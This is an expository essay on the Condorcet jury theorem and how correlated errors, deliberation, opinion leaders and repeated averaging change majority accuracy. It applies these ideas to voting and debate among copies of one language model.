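# Deliberation, lost independence and the Condorcet jury theorem

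## Condorcet's theorem and what it assumes

Condorcet's jury theorem is a result in probability theory about groups that choose by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of picking the correct answer and that the votes are independent of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the result in 1785. *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) describes his aim as finding the conditions under which the decision of an assembly or tribunal is probably true. Scholars then largely forgot the theorem until Duncan Black, who studied the theory of committees,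 rediscovered it in the 1950s. Some political theorists now base much of their case for democracy on it.

Juries and committees, however, usually talk before they vote. Discussion can correct a juror who has missed something, but it can also lead the jurors into the same mistake, in which case majority voting improves accuracy less than the theorem predicts. Democratic theorists have long disputed the balance between these effects. The question has come up again for language models, because several agents run from one model can either vote separately or read one another's answers first.

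### The formula and why it works

Write p for a voter's competence, the probability that the voter's answer is correct. Let n be the number of voters, odd so that ties cannot occur, and let m = (n + 1)/2 be the smallest majority. For independent voters of equal competence, the probability of exactly k correct votes is C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing which k of the n voters get it right. Majority accuracy, the probability that the majority's answer is correct, adds this up over every k large enough to win:

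Pₙ = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from m to n

If three voters each have competence 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so their majority is right with probability 0.648. The probability is 0.600 for one voter, 0.683 for five, 0.733 for nine and about 0.846 for 25. For the same competence, *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin 2001) gives 0.926 for 51 voters and 0.979 for 101. How fast the probability rises with group size depends heavily on competence. At a competence of 0.51, List and Goodin's figure for 1,001 voters is only 0.737. At 0.8, 13 voters already exceed 0.99, according to *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld 1983).

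To see why accuracy rises with group size, suppose that two voters join a group with an odd number of members. They can change the outcome only if the existing group is split by one vote. They then overturn a correct decision if both are wrong, and correct a wrong one if both are right. Subtracting the probability of the first change from that of the second, as a recursion formula in Grofman and colleagues does, gives a net gain in accuracy of C(n, m) [p(1 − p)]ᵐ (2p − 1), where n is the original group size, m is (n + 1)/2 and p is each voter's competence. The sign depends only on the last factor, which is positive whenever p exceeds one half. At a competence of 0.6, going from one voter to three adds 0.048, while going from nine to eleven adds only 0.020.

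By the law of large numbers, the majority's accuracy approaches 1 as voters are added. The share of correct votes is p on average, and its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)/n), shrinks as n grows. If p is 0.6, the majority errs only when the share of correct votes is at least 0.1 below its average. That shortfall is about one standard deviation for 25 voters, which happens fairly often, but ten standard deviations for 2,400 voters, which almost never happens.

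The result reverses when voters are more often wrong than right. If each voter has a competence of 0.4, a majority of 25 is right only about 15 per cent of the time, far less often than a single voter, and adding more voters lowers that figure further. At a competence of exactly one half, the number of voters makes no difference.

### The other assumptions

Grofman and colleagues list five assumptions behind the theorem: votes are independent, all voters are equally competent, a simple majority decides, there are exactly two alternatives, one of them correct, and each is equally likely to be the correct one before the vote. Some of these assumptions matter less than they seem to.

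The theorem assumes that all voters are equally competent. Owen and colleagues proved that majority accuracy still tends to 1 if the average competence of a large group is above one half, however much its members differ. In a small group, an average above one half does not guarantee that the majority is more likely to be right than wrong. For example, if one voter is always right and two are each right 28 per cent of the time, average competence is 0.52, but the majority is right with probability 0.4816. When competence varies, accuracy also need not rise steadily as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems*, a 2020 handbook chapter, that if each new voter is sufficiently weaker than the last, accuracy can fall towards one half.

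The theorem can also be extended to more than two options. List and Goodin did this for plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins. They showed that if independent voters are each more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, the probability that the correct option wins tends to 1 as the number of voters grows. The result can hold even when each voter is right well under half the time. With five options, for example, if each voter chooses the correct one 35 per cent of the time and no wrong one more than 20 per cent of the time, a group of 51 picks the correct option with probability 0.883.

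The formula doesn't use the even prior odds, but they matter when judging how far to trust the result of a vote. If the prior odds are even and every voter has competence 0.6, each vote in the winning margin multiplies the odds in favour of the winning answer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A split of 13 to 12 therefore gives odds of 3 to 2, the same as a single voter's answer would, while 15 to 10 gives about 7.6 to 1. Treating a large margin as strong evidence in this way depends on all the votes being independent.

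### What a secret ballot secures

Votes can be independent in two senses. They are causally independent when none of them influences another, and probabilistically independent when knowing whether one voter is right doesn't help you predict whether another is. The theorem requires probabilistic independence. *Jury Theorems* (2021), Dietrich and Spiekermann's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls it a tempting mistake to think that causal independence is enough.

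Suppose several jurors hear the same witness, never speak to one another and vote by secret ballot. In this invented example, the witness is reliable in 80 per cent of cases, and each juror then reaches the correct verdict with probability 0.7. In the other 20 per cent, the witness misleads them, and each is correct with probability only 0.2. Each juror's overall competence is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, the same as before.

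Learning that one juror got the verdict right raises the probability that the witness was reliable from 0.8 to about 0.93, and so raises the chance that the next juror is right from 0.6 to two thirds. Learning that the first juror was wrong would instead lower that chance to one half. Each vote carries information about the rest, even though no vote influenced any other, because the witness is a common cause, meaning something that affects several votes at once. Adding jurors cannot raise this panel's accuracy above 0.8, because the majority of a large panel goes wrong whenever the witness misleads it.

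Witnesses are the most obvious common cause of jurors' votes, but there are others. Dietrich and Spiekermann mention an overheated courtroom, which has no bearing on guilt but impairs every juror's judgment. They also describe a subtler common cause, which is whether the defendant is in fact guilty. If guilt is easier to recognise than innocence, jurors tend to be right together when the defendant is guilty and wrong together when the defendant is innocent. Keeping the jurors in separate rooms does not remove these causes. Whether a theorem can allow for them by treating them as given is a separate question.

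### What discussion can change

Discussion affects both each voter's competence and the dependence between voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a vote as the effect of a voter's sources, meaning the evidence and intellectual influences behind it. When people deliberate, they share their sources, so a source that used to reach one voter now reaches several.

Suppose that a trial has two witnesses, and that half of the jurors heard one and half heard the other. Once the jurors share what they heard, each can consider both testimonies, which should improve their judgment. But they now all rely on the same evidence, so if the two testimonies together point the wrong way, no unaffected half of the jury is left to counter the error. A secret ballot afterwards still keeps one juror's vote from swaying another's, but it cannot undo what the jurors have already told each other.

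The size of either effect depends on the group. According to the encyclopedia, members who already know the same things and reason alike have little to tell one another, while a mixed group has more to pool. The encyclopedia conjectures that discussion usually raises competence, and gives a hypothetical rise from 0.4 to 0.8 as an illustration. It also allows that discussion can do harm. Misleading evidence may spread, a poor judge may become the group's opinion leader, or a cascade may start, in which voters follow earlier answers and ignore their own information.

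### Voters made from one language model

Grofman and colleagues remarked in 1983 that relabelling the variables would make theorems like Condorcet's relevant to artificial intelligence. The relabelling is easy for language models once one understands how a model produces an answer.

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To sample an answer, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the draws are random, asking the same question twice can produce different reasoning and a different conclusion. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. When it is close to zero, the software nearly always picks the most probable token, and the answers hardly differ. The model's competence on a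 question is the probability that a sampled answer is correct. If about 60 of every 100 sampled answers are correct, its competence on that question is about 0.6.

Copies are several agents run from the same trained model. They have the same parameters (the numbers set by training) and differ only in their random draws, their prompt (the instructions they receive) or their context (the other text they are given). If every copy has the same prompt and context, all are equally competent by construction, which cannot be guaranteed for a human jury. But every copy also shares whatever errors the model learned in training, so the trained model is a common cause, much as the witness was.

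The simplest way to let copies of a model vote is self-consistency, which means drawing several answers from one model, with no communication between runs, and taking the most common. For example, someone might give the model the same arithmetic problem in 25 separate runs. The software discards the working and compares the final answers. If 14 runs end in 72, seven in 68 and the rest in various other numbers, it returns 72, the plurality winner. No run has read another, so the answers are causally independent, but as with the jurors, they may still tend to be wrong on the same problems.

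Debate also begins with several copies, say three, answering the question separately. The majority among these answers is the first-round vote. In a round of debate, the software adds the other two copies' answers and reasons to each copy's context and asks it to reconsider. Each copy then samples a new answer, which may repeat its earlier one. After one or more rounds, a vote on the last set of answers decides the result. The exchange doesn't change the parameters, so the copies influence each other only through the text they read, which can spread both persuasive arguments and confidently stated errors.

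In the limiting case, discussion always brings all the voters, whether jurors or copies of one model, to the same answer. However many there are, they then count as one voter, and majority accuracy equals their competence after the discussion. If they began as independent voters of competence 0.6, discussion has to raise that competence to 0.683 in a group of five just to match the accuracy of a vote without discussion. A group of nine has to reach 0.733, and a group of 25 about 0.846. Real discussions seldom remove all disagreement, and real voters are seldom independent at the start, so the required gain is usually smaller. Copies of one model may have less independence to lose than people do, but they may also have less to share with each other. In either case, discussion improves majority accuracy only if it raises competence by enough to make up for the lost independence.

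## What shared errors do to a majority vote

A majority vote cancels errors only when the voters make them on different questions. The usual measure of how strongly two voters' errors coincide is the correlation coefficient r between their results, where a result is 1 if the voter is right and 0 if the voter is wrong. If both voters have competence p, then r = (c − p²) / (p(1 − p)), where c is the probability that both are right. It is 0 when the two results are independent and 1 when the voters are right on exactly the same questions.

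Voters can agree often even when their votes are only weakly correlated. Two independent voters of competence 0.9 give the same answer to 82 per cent of yes-or-no questions, because both are usually right. Correlation measures agreement beyond what competence alone would produce.

### How many independent voters a group is worth

Suppose that n voters all have competence p and that every pair has correlation r. Each result has variance p(1 − p), and each pair of results has covariance r p(1 − p). The variance of the number of correct votes is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair. Dividing the number of correct votes by n turns it into a share and divides the variance by n², so

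Var(share of correct votes) = p(1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

When r is positive, the variance of the share of correct votes never falls below r p(1 − p), however many voters join. The law-of-large-numbers argument for Condorcet's theorem then fails, because the share keeps varying from question to question even in a very large group.

A group of n* independent voters would have a variance of p(1 − p)/n*. Setting this equal to the variance above gives the effective number of voters, which is the number of independent voters whose vote share would vary as much as that of the correlated group:

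n* = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Nine voters with a correlation of 0.3 count as 9/3.4, or about 2.6, independent voters. Twenty-five count as about 3.0, and the effective number never exceeds 1/r, or about 3.3, however many voters are added. Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to detect in a small sample of votes, limits the effective number to 20. If all voters are equally competent but the correlation varies between pairs, the formula still holds with r as the average over all pairs.

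When a common cause produces the correlation and the votes are otherwise independent, r depends only on how much the cause changes the voters' competence. For the jurors who all heard one witness, competence is either 0.7 or 0.2, with an average of 0.6 and a variance of 0.04. Dividing the variance by 0.6 × 0.4 gives a correlation of one sixth, so the panel never counts as more than six independent jurors.

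### The same correlation can go with different accuracy

The effective number matches the spread of the vote share, but it does not alone determine majority accuracy. An unlimited panel of those jurors has an effective number of six, yet its majority is right with probability 0.8, while seven independent voters of competence 0.6 reach only 0.710. Majority accuracy depends on how often the share of correct votes falls below one half, which can differ considerably between two distributions with the same average and variance.

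Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet’s Jury Theorem*, calculated how much majority accuracy can vary in a jury of three when each juror's competence is fixed at 0.75 and each pair's correlation at 0.2. Depending on the pattern of votes, it ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. With the same moderate correlation, a jury can therefore be less accurate than a single juror, who is right with probability 0.75, or more accurate than three independent jurors, whose majority is right with probability 0.844.

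The difference comes from how the errors are distributed across cases. At a competence of 0.75, three jurors make 0.75 errors per case on average, whatever the pattern. In Kaniovski's best case, all three are wrong together in 10 per cent of cases and exactly one is wrong in another 45 per cent. The lone errors don't change the verdict, and each wrong verdict takes three errors when two would have been enough. In the worst case, exactly two jurors are wrong in 30 per cent of cases, so each wrong verdict takes only two errors. Telling these patterns apart requires knowing how errors coincide among all three jurors as well as between pairs. Larger juries require the same information for groups of four, five and so on, and Kaniovski notes that estimating it takes a great deal of voting data.

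### The error floor

In practice, researchers often assume a pattern. One popular choice is the one-factor Gaussian model, which Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, apply to language models that approve or reject proposals. Each voter i has a hidden score

Zᵢ = √ρ W + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ

where W is a factor that all voters share and εᵢ belongs to voter i alone. All of these are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. A voter is right if the score falls below the cutoff Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is less than x. Each voter then has competence p, and ρ is the correlation between any two voters' scores. One can think of a high W as a misleading question, which raises everyone's score and so makes everyone more likely to be wrong.

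Now hold W fixed at some value w. The remaining randomness belongs to the individual voters, so their votes are independent, and each is correct with probability Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ w)/√(1 − ρ)). By Condorcet's theorem, an unlimited group is certain to be right if this probability is above one half and certain to be wrong if it is below. It is below one half exactly when w is greater than Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ. The error floor, meaning the error rate that remains however many correlated voters are added, is the probability of drawing such a W:

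Error floor = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

For a competence of 0.8 and a ρ of 0.6, the cutoff is 0.842 and √ρ is 0.775, so the majority fails when W exceeds about 1.09, which happens about 14 per cent of the time. A single voter errs 20 per cent of the time, so even an unlimited number of voters removes less than a third of the errors. The error rate with unlimited voters would be about 6 per cent if ρ were 0.3, and below 0.5 per cent if ρ were 0.1. A ρ near 0.6 is realistic for some groups, since it is close to the average that Li and Hai estimated between openly released language models from different families.

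In this formula, ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, not the votes. The two correlations differ because a vote records only which side of the cutoff a score fell on. At a competence of 0.8, a score correlation of 0.6 produces a vote correlation of only about 0.37. Using the vote correlation as ρ would give a floor of about 8 per cent, which is far too low.

The floor also depends on the bell-shaped distribution of W, which always leaves some chance that a question will mislead most voters. Suppose every voter is certain to be right on 60 per cent of questions and has a competence of 0.51 on the other 40 per cent. An unlimited majority would get every question right, so there would be no floor. If competence on the harder questions were 0.49, an unlimited majority would get all of them wrong, and the floor would be 40 per cent. Yet overall competence is about 0.80 in both cases,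 and the vote correlation is 0.37 in one and 0.38 in the other, almost the same as in the Gaussian example. A trial with small groups would barely distinguish the two cases, since nine voters would be right about 81 per cent of the time in the first and 79 per cent in the second.

When voters are alike and a common cause accounts for all the dependence between them, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches the probability that their competence exceeds one half as the electorate grows. Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004), in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, describe an electorate whose competence is itself random. If competence is equally likely to take any value between 0.2 and 1, for instance, it averages 0.6 but exceeds one half only 62.5 per cent of the time, so the majority's accuracy approaches 62.5 per cent. For the jurors with the shared witness, whose competence also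 averages 0.6, the limit is 80 per cent.

### When extra voters lower accuracy

With a mix of questions, adding voters can even make a group less accurate. Suppose that voters have a competence of 0.9 on 70 per cent of questions and 0.3 on the other 30 per cent, where most of them fall for the same plausible mistake. On any given question they answer independently. The percentage of correct answers then changes with the size of the group as follows:

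| Voters | Easier questions | Misleading questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 30.0 | 72.0 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 21.6 | 74.5 |
| 5 | 99.1 | 16.3 | 74.3 |
| 9 | 99.9 | 9.9 | 72.9 |
| 13 | 99.99 | 6.2 | 71.9 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 0 | 70.0 |

Adding voters makes the majority more accurate on the easier questions and more reliably wrong on the misleading ones. At first the gains are larger than the losses. Going from one voter to three adds 5.0 percentage points to overall accuracy through the easier questions and subtracts 2.5 through the misleading ones. But three voters already get nearly all the easier questions right, so the next two add only 1.4 points there, while they subtract 1.6 through the misleading ones. With thirteen or more voters, the group is less accurate than a single voter.

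The voters in this example have not talked to each other, and the correlation of 0.375 between their votes comes entirely from the questions. An observer who knew only that average competence was 0.72 and assumed independence would expect a majority of nine voters to be right 92.4 per cent of the time, instead of 72.9. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, regards the steady improvement with group size as Condorcet's own contribution, since mathematicians already knew the law of large numbers. That steady improvement does not occur here, even though average competence is well above one half.

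### What large groups need

Large groups can still succeed if the average correlation between votes is weak enough. A majority errs only if the share of correct votes falls at least p − ½ below its average. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity strays far from its average, the probability of such a fall is at most the variance of the share divided by (p − ½)². If the average correlation tends to zero as the group grows, then by the variance formula the variance also tends to zero, and majority accuracy tends to 1. This holds even if some pairs of voters remain strongly correlated.

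Ladha (1991), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, gave an early condition under which the theorem still holds when votes are positively correlated. As Kaniovski summarises it, the theorem holds if the average correlation is below a limit that falls as the jury grows. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a jury that exceeds the limit may still do better than its members.

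*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) extends the large-group result to a wide class of voting rules, including plurality. The theorem assumes that each voter leans towards the correct answer by some minimum margin, and that the average variance of the votes grows more slowly than the group, which is automatic when people choose from a fixed list of answers. It also requires the average covariance between voters to tend to zero as the group grows, which is the demanding condition. The mixture of easier and misleading questions fails this condition because its covariance stays at 0.0756 however many voters join.

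Pivato shows that local ties between voters can satisfy this condition. Suppose an electorate consists of circles of eleven friends, with a correlation of 0.5 within each circle and none between circles. Then 660 voters count as 110 independent voters, and 6,600 count as 1,100, so the effective number grows without limit as the electorate grows. In his network model, the guarantee holds if the average voter's number of connections grows more slowly than the electorate. It fails if any two members have the same fixed chance of being connected, because each new member is then tied to a constant fraction of the group. A news source that everyone relies on causes the same problem.

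He also applies the theorem to a model of deliberation in which people revise their opinions by averaging them with those of others. If a group meets the theorem's conditions before deliberating, it still meets them afterwards, provided that no individual has too much influence. This result applies only to very large groups, so it does not show whether a committee of nine would have done better by voting without discussion.

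Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, studied how majority accuracy rises or falls under two models of dependence. According to Kaniovski, the dependence comes from an opinion leader or an outside factor, such as the quality of the evidence in court. They also compared direct majorities with indirect ones, in which subgroups vote first and the majority of subgroups decides.

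When votes are dependent, giving each bloc one vote can be more accurate than a direct vote. For example, suppose nine voters of competence 0.6 form blocs of five, two and two, where each bloc always votes as one and the blocs are independent of each other. In a direct vote the bloc of five always wins, so accuracy is 0.6. If each bloc has one vote, accuracy is 0.648, the same as for three independent voters.

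Häggström and his co-authors bound the majority's error without using correlations between pairs of voters. They define a voter's effect as the probability that the group is right when that voter is right, minus the probability that it is right when that voter is wrong. If every voter has competence p above one half and no voter's effect exceeds δ, the majority errs with probability at most δ p(1 − p)/(p − ½). Whenever the majority is wrong, the share of correct votes is at least p − ½ below its average of p, so the majority can be wrong often only if individual votes are strongly linked to the outcome.

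When competence is 0.6 and each juror's effect is at most 0.01, the error rate is at most 2.4 per cent. This limit is loose when effects are large. For an unlimited panel of jurors with the shared witness, each juror's effect is one third, so the limit is 80 per cent, although the true error rate is 20 per cent.

### When correlation is harmless and when it helps

Most committees are too small for these limits to be very informative. Kaniovski proved two theorems for juries of fixed size, and correlation matters in only one of them. Both assume that jurors are equally competent and that every pair of jurors has the same correlation, but they make different assumptions about the rest of the voting pattern.

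One theorem assumes that jurors' votes have no dependence beyond that between pairs. Under this assumption, positive correlation lowers the accuracy of a jury whose members are each better than chance. If each juror is right with probability p and the correlation between any two votes is r, three jurors gain p(1 − p)(2p − 1)(1 − 3r) over a single juror, so they do better than one only if the correlation is below one third. For example, when p is 0.6 and r is 0.4, three jurors are right with probability 0.590. Enlarging a positively correlated jury can lower its accuracy up to a certain size and raise it after that. But the assumption cannot hold for n jurors if the correlation exceeds 2/(n − 1), which is 0.25 for nine jurors, so the theorem covers large juries only when the correlation is weak.

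The other theorem uses the voting pattern closest to independence, measured by squared differences in probability, among those with the required correlation. In this pattern, correlation has no effect on majority accuracy. With three jurors of competence 0.75, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.2 makes a unanimous correct verdict more likely (0.478 instead of 0.422) but makes a correct two-to-one verdict less likely by the same amount, so majority accuracy stays at 0.844. These changes no longer cancel out if the jurors differ in competence or if a conviction takes more than a simple majority. Nothing suggests that real juries follow this particular pattern, but the theorem shows that positive correlation does not always reduce accuracy.

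Correlation can also be harmless in very large groups if the common cause never pushes competence below one half. Suppose that voters have a competence of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.6 on the rest. As the number of voters grows without limit, the probability that the majority is right approaches one on every question, although the correlation of 0.12 limits the effective number of voters to about eight. Correlation still makes small groups less accurate. A majority of nine such voters is right 86.6 per cent of the time, while a majority of nine independent voters with the same average competence would be right 95.1 per cent of the time.

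If voters are worse than chance, positive correlation usually makes their majority more accurate. If voters of competence 0.4 all gave the same answer, the majority would be right 40 per cent of the time, however many voters there were.

When voters' errors are negatively correlated, one voter tends to be right where another is wrong, and the majority can be far more accurate than it would be if the voters were independent. If exactly one of three voters, chosen at random, is wrong on each question, each voter has a competence of two thirds and each pair has a correlation of −0.5, but the majority is always right. A majority of three independent voters with the same competence would be right 74 per cent of the time.

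Pivato argues that no amount of negative correlation is harmful in a large group, because it only reduces the variance of the vote share. This is not guaranteed in a small group. Kaniovski found that for three jurors who are each right half the time, with a correlation of −0.2, majority accuracy could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

However, strong negative correlation across a whole group is impossible. Two voters can always disagree on a yes-or-no question, but a third must side with one of them. Because the variance of the number of correct votes cannot be negative, the average correlation among n voters of equal competence cannot fall below −1/(n − 1), which is −0.125 for nine voters. Pivato suggests that people who think differently, or who hear opposing sides as jurors do in an adversarial trial, may share fewer errors. He adds that opposing political factions might have the same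 effect, but that the correlation within each faction could outweigh the benefit.

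## The case for voting before anyone talks

Counting votes helps only if the voters might have answered differently from one another. Discussion tends to make people's answers more alike, which is a reason to collect the votes first. The group can still talk and vote again afterwards, but if it talks first, nobody can find out what each member would have answered alone.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau made an early version of this argument in *The Social Contract* in 1762, 23 years before Condorcet published his theorem. In the chapter *Whether the General Will Is Fallible* (Standard Ebooks edition), he considers well-informed citizens who decide without communicating. He claims that the many small differences between them would always add up to the general will, his term for the will that aims at the common interest. Once factions form, he says, there are only as many votes as factions. He would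 prefer no factions, but if they exist, he wants them to be numerous and equal.

Condorcet's formula supports that advice. Nine independent voters of competence 0.6 have a majority accuracy of 0.733. If they form three equal factions that each vote as one, that accuracy falls to 0.648. A faction of five, like the largest bloc in the earlier example, would lower it to 0.6.

Grofman and Feld (1988), in *Rousseau's General Will*, interpret Rousseau through Condorcet's theorem. On their reading, Rousseau and Condorcet both assume that there is a common good, that citizens sometimes misjudge it, and that a vote of the whole assembly is the most reliable way to find it. This interpretation fits Rousseau's remark about communication, but he gives no probabilities in that chapter, and he objects more to factions with their own interests than to honest conversation.

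Today people often call the benefit of combining many judgments the wisdom of crowds, after James Surowiecki's 2004 book. In *How Communication Can Make Voters Choose Less Well*, Hahn, von Sydow and Merdes (2018) conclude from Ladha's work on correlated votes that a voter of below-average competence can make a group more accurate by being different enough from the others, and that an expert can make it less accurate if too many members follow the expert's opinion.

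### How much discussion has to teach

If discussion makes all the members of a group vote as one, it has to raise their competence above the accuracy of the vote they could have taken beforehand. This break-even level depends on the size of the group and on the competence its members started with:

| Competence before discussion | 5 voters | 9 voters | 25 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.593 | 0.621 | 0.694 |
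| 0.60 | 0.683 | 0.733 | 0.846 |
| 0.70 | 0.837 | 0.901 | 0.983 |
| 0.80 | 0.942 | 0.980 | 0.9996 |

The larger the group, the more its members must learn from discussion to make up for their lost independence. Twenty-five voters who are each wrong 30 per cent of the time would have to cut their individual error rates to less than 2 per cent.

In *More, better or different?*, Arrhenius and Markström (2024) calculate how much faster a lone expert must learn than the members of a group to match the group's majority, if everyone starts at a competence of one half. While competence is only slightly better than chance, the expert must learn 3/2 times as fast for a group of three, 15/8 for five, 35/16 for seven, and roughly √(2n/π) for a large group of n. The same ratios apply to discussion that leads everyone to vote alike. To match the majority of an independent vote, five voters must nearly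 double the small margin by which their competence exceeds one half, and 25 must roughly quadruple it.

These requirements are lower if some disagreement survives. Suppose that discussion produces complete agreement on half of the questions and leaves votes independent on the other half, and that voters are equally competent on both halves. If individual competence starts at 0.6, discussion must then raise it to 0.631 for a group of five to break even, and to about 0.71 for a group of 25.

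The comparison also ignores the cost of extra voters. Arrhenius and Markström considered a committee with a fixed salary budget, where more members means less working time for each. If everyone starts at chance and learns at a constant rate, the members of a committee of seven have to learn more than three times as fast as a person working alone before their majority can do better, and the members of a committee of eleven more than four times as fast. Dividing the work among people who study separately doesn't achieve this, so they conclude that the members need to communicate. They found an exception when there is a limit on how competent study can make people. If nobody's competence can rise above two thirds, the majority of three voters with enough time is right with probability 0.74, which beats a single voter without anyone learning faster.

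### Following an opinion leader

Discussion can make votes more alike without making voters more competent. In the model that Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced in 1989, each voter's private judgment is right with probability p, and so is the judgment of an opinion leader who does not vote. Each voter adopts the leader's opinion with probability π and otherwise relies on private judgment. According to Karge's *Bridging Dependence* (2026), each voter is then right with probability p + π(1 − p) when the leader is right and p(1 − π) when the leader is wrong. Each voter's overall probability of being right is still p.

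Nine voters who each have a competence of 0.6 and vote independently reach the right majority decision with probability 0.733. If each instead follows a leader 20 per cent of the time, their competence is 0.68 when the leader is right and 0.48 when the leader is wrong, and their majority is right with probability 0.875 or 0.451 respectively. As the leader is right 60 per cent of the time, majority accuracy is 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.451, or 0.705. If they follow the leader half the time, their competence is either 0.8 or 0.3, and majority accuracy falls to 0.628.

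Karge shows that the correlation between two votes in this model is π², because the votes are connected only when both voters copy the leader, which happens with probability π². If voters follow the leader 20 per cent of the time, the correlation is only 0.04, and if they follow half the time, it is 0.25.

Even the weaker influence greatly reduces majority accuracy in a large electorate. At 20 per cent influence, majority accuracy rises to 0.750 for 25 voters, but it is only 0.641 for 1,001 and approaches 0.6 as the electorate grows, because the majority in a large electorate is wrong whenever the leader is. (Hahn and colleagues give 0.6 for any group size, but it is correct only in the limit.) If influence is below one sixth, a correlation of about 0.028, each voter remains better than chance even when the leader is wrong, and majority accuracy approaches certainty as the electorate grows.

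A sufficiently competent leader can make up for the lost independence. If the nine voters follow the leader half the time, their majority is as accurate as it would be under independent voting when the leader is right 72 per cent of the time. A leader who is right 80 per cent of the time raises the majority's accuracy to 0.804. But the same leader lowers the accuracy of a 25-voter majority from 0.846 to 0.803, because that majority was already more accurate than the leader.

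### Averaging with neighbours

In conversation, people may also move gradually towards the views of those around them. The statistician Morris DeGroot modelled this in 1974 as repeated averaging. Each person i holds an opinion xᵢ, a number, and in every round replaces it with a weighted average of the opinions in the group:

new xᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j's opinion, and each person's weights add up to 1. If everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, and gives some weight to their own opinion, the opinions converge on a single number. That number is a weighted average of their initial opinions, in which each person's weight measures their long-run influence.

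Suppose five people start with independent opinions, each correct with probability 0.6 and coded 1 if correct and 0 if not. One of them, the chair, listens to everybody, while the other four listen only to the chair. Everyone gives equal weight to their own opinion and each opinion they hear. The chair ends up with 5/13 of the influence and each of the others with 2/13. The group settles on the correct answer if the average of the starting opinions, weighted by influence, is above one half. This happens when the chair and at least one other person were right at the start, or when all four of the others were. The group is therefore correct with probability 0.636, compared with 0.683 for a simple majority vote on the starting opinions. In larger groups with the same structure, the chair's share of the influence falls only to one third, and the group's accuracy approaches 0.6, the same as the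 chair's own.

The loss in this example comes from unequal influence. If all five people listened equally to one another, each person's opinion after one round of averaging would equal the share of correct opinions in the group. They would then all vote with the original majority. Their votes would be perfectly correlated, but they would still be right with probability 0.683. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) summarises a related result for large societies, which Golub and Jackson proved in 2010. As a society grows, the consensus it reaches by averaging is correct with high probability, provided that no person or small group keeps a disproportionate influence.

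### Hearing the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect means treating reports as independent when they come from the same source. Suppose that each member of a panel of five has independent evidence and a competence of 0.6. One member tells two clerks her verdict, and each clerk repeats it to the other four members as his own. The four assume that the clerks also have independent evidence and a competence of 0.6, so they let the two reports outweigh their own evidence and vote as the first member did. The panel is then right with probability 0.6. If the four had known that both reports came from one person, they would have had only one opinion to weigh against their own. Had they then followed their own evidence, the panel would have been right with probability 0.683, with each member's competence still at 0.6.

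Repetition can also make people too confident. If a clerk repeats a member's own verdict back to her, she may mistake it for independent support. She would then put her odds of being right at 2.25 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1, and her confidence would rise from 60 to 69 per cent without any new evidence.

Hahn and colleagues simulated voters who cannot trace where their neighbours' claims come from. Groups of 4 to 100 agents judged whether a proposition was true. Over 50 time steps, the agents occasionally received information from the world that was correct 55, 66 or 75 per cent of the time, depending on the run. They also communicated through a network with short paths between members but few links. An agent told its neighbours that the proposition was true or false only if it was more than 80 per cent sure, and it did not share its evidence. For each network, the researchers simulated an equal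 number of "shadow" agents, who received the same information from the world but never communicated.

Communication made individual agents more accurate but made their majority less accurate than the shadow agents' majority. When information from the world was right 55 per cent of the time, the communicating majority was almost 20 percentage points less accurate, even in the largest groups. The researchers averaged 100 runs for each setting, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. Voting improved accuracy more when agents received more information from the world and communicated less.

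Some of the harm probably came from misplaced trust. In one version, agents assumed that every source was right 66 per cent of the time, so they spoke up once they had received three more reports on one side than the other. If they had known that their information was right only 55 per cent of the time, they would have waited for a lead of seven. In the other version, agents judged their sources' reliability by how well the reports matched their own beliefs, but they did no better. Hahn and colleagues suggest that social media could make an electorate collectively more ignorant even if individual voters know as much as before. Their simulations show how this could happen but don't test whether it has.

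### Leaders who never change their minds

Braha and de Aguiar study voters who have no information of their own. A few leaders hold fixed opinions, some correct and some not. At each step, a randomly chosen voter consults another person, who may be a leader or a fellow voter. The voter copies that person's opinion with probability q and otherwise adopts the opposite one. After many such steps, everyone except the leaders votes. For comparison, they calculate what would happen if voters consulted only the leaders. They prove that consulting one another lowers majority accuracy whenever most leaders are right, voters copy more often than they oppose, and anyone can consult anyone.

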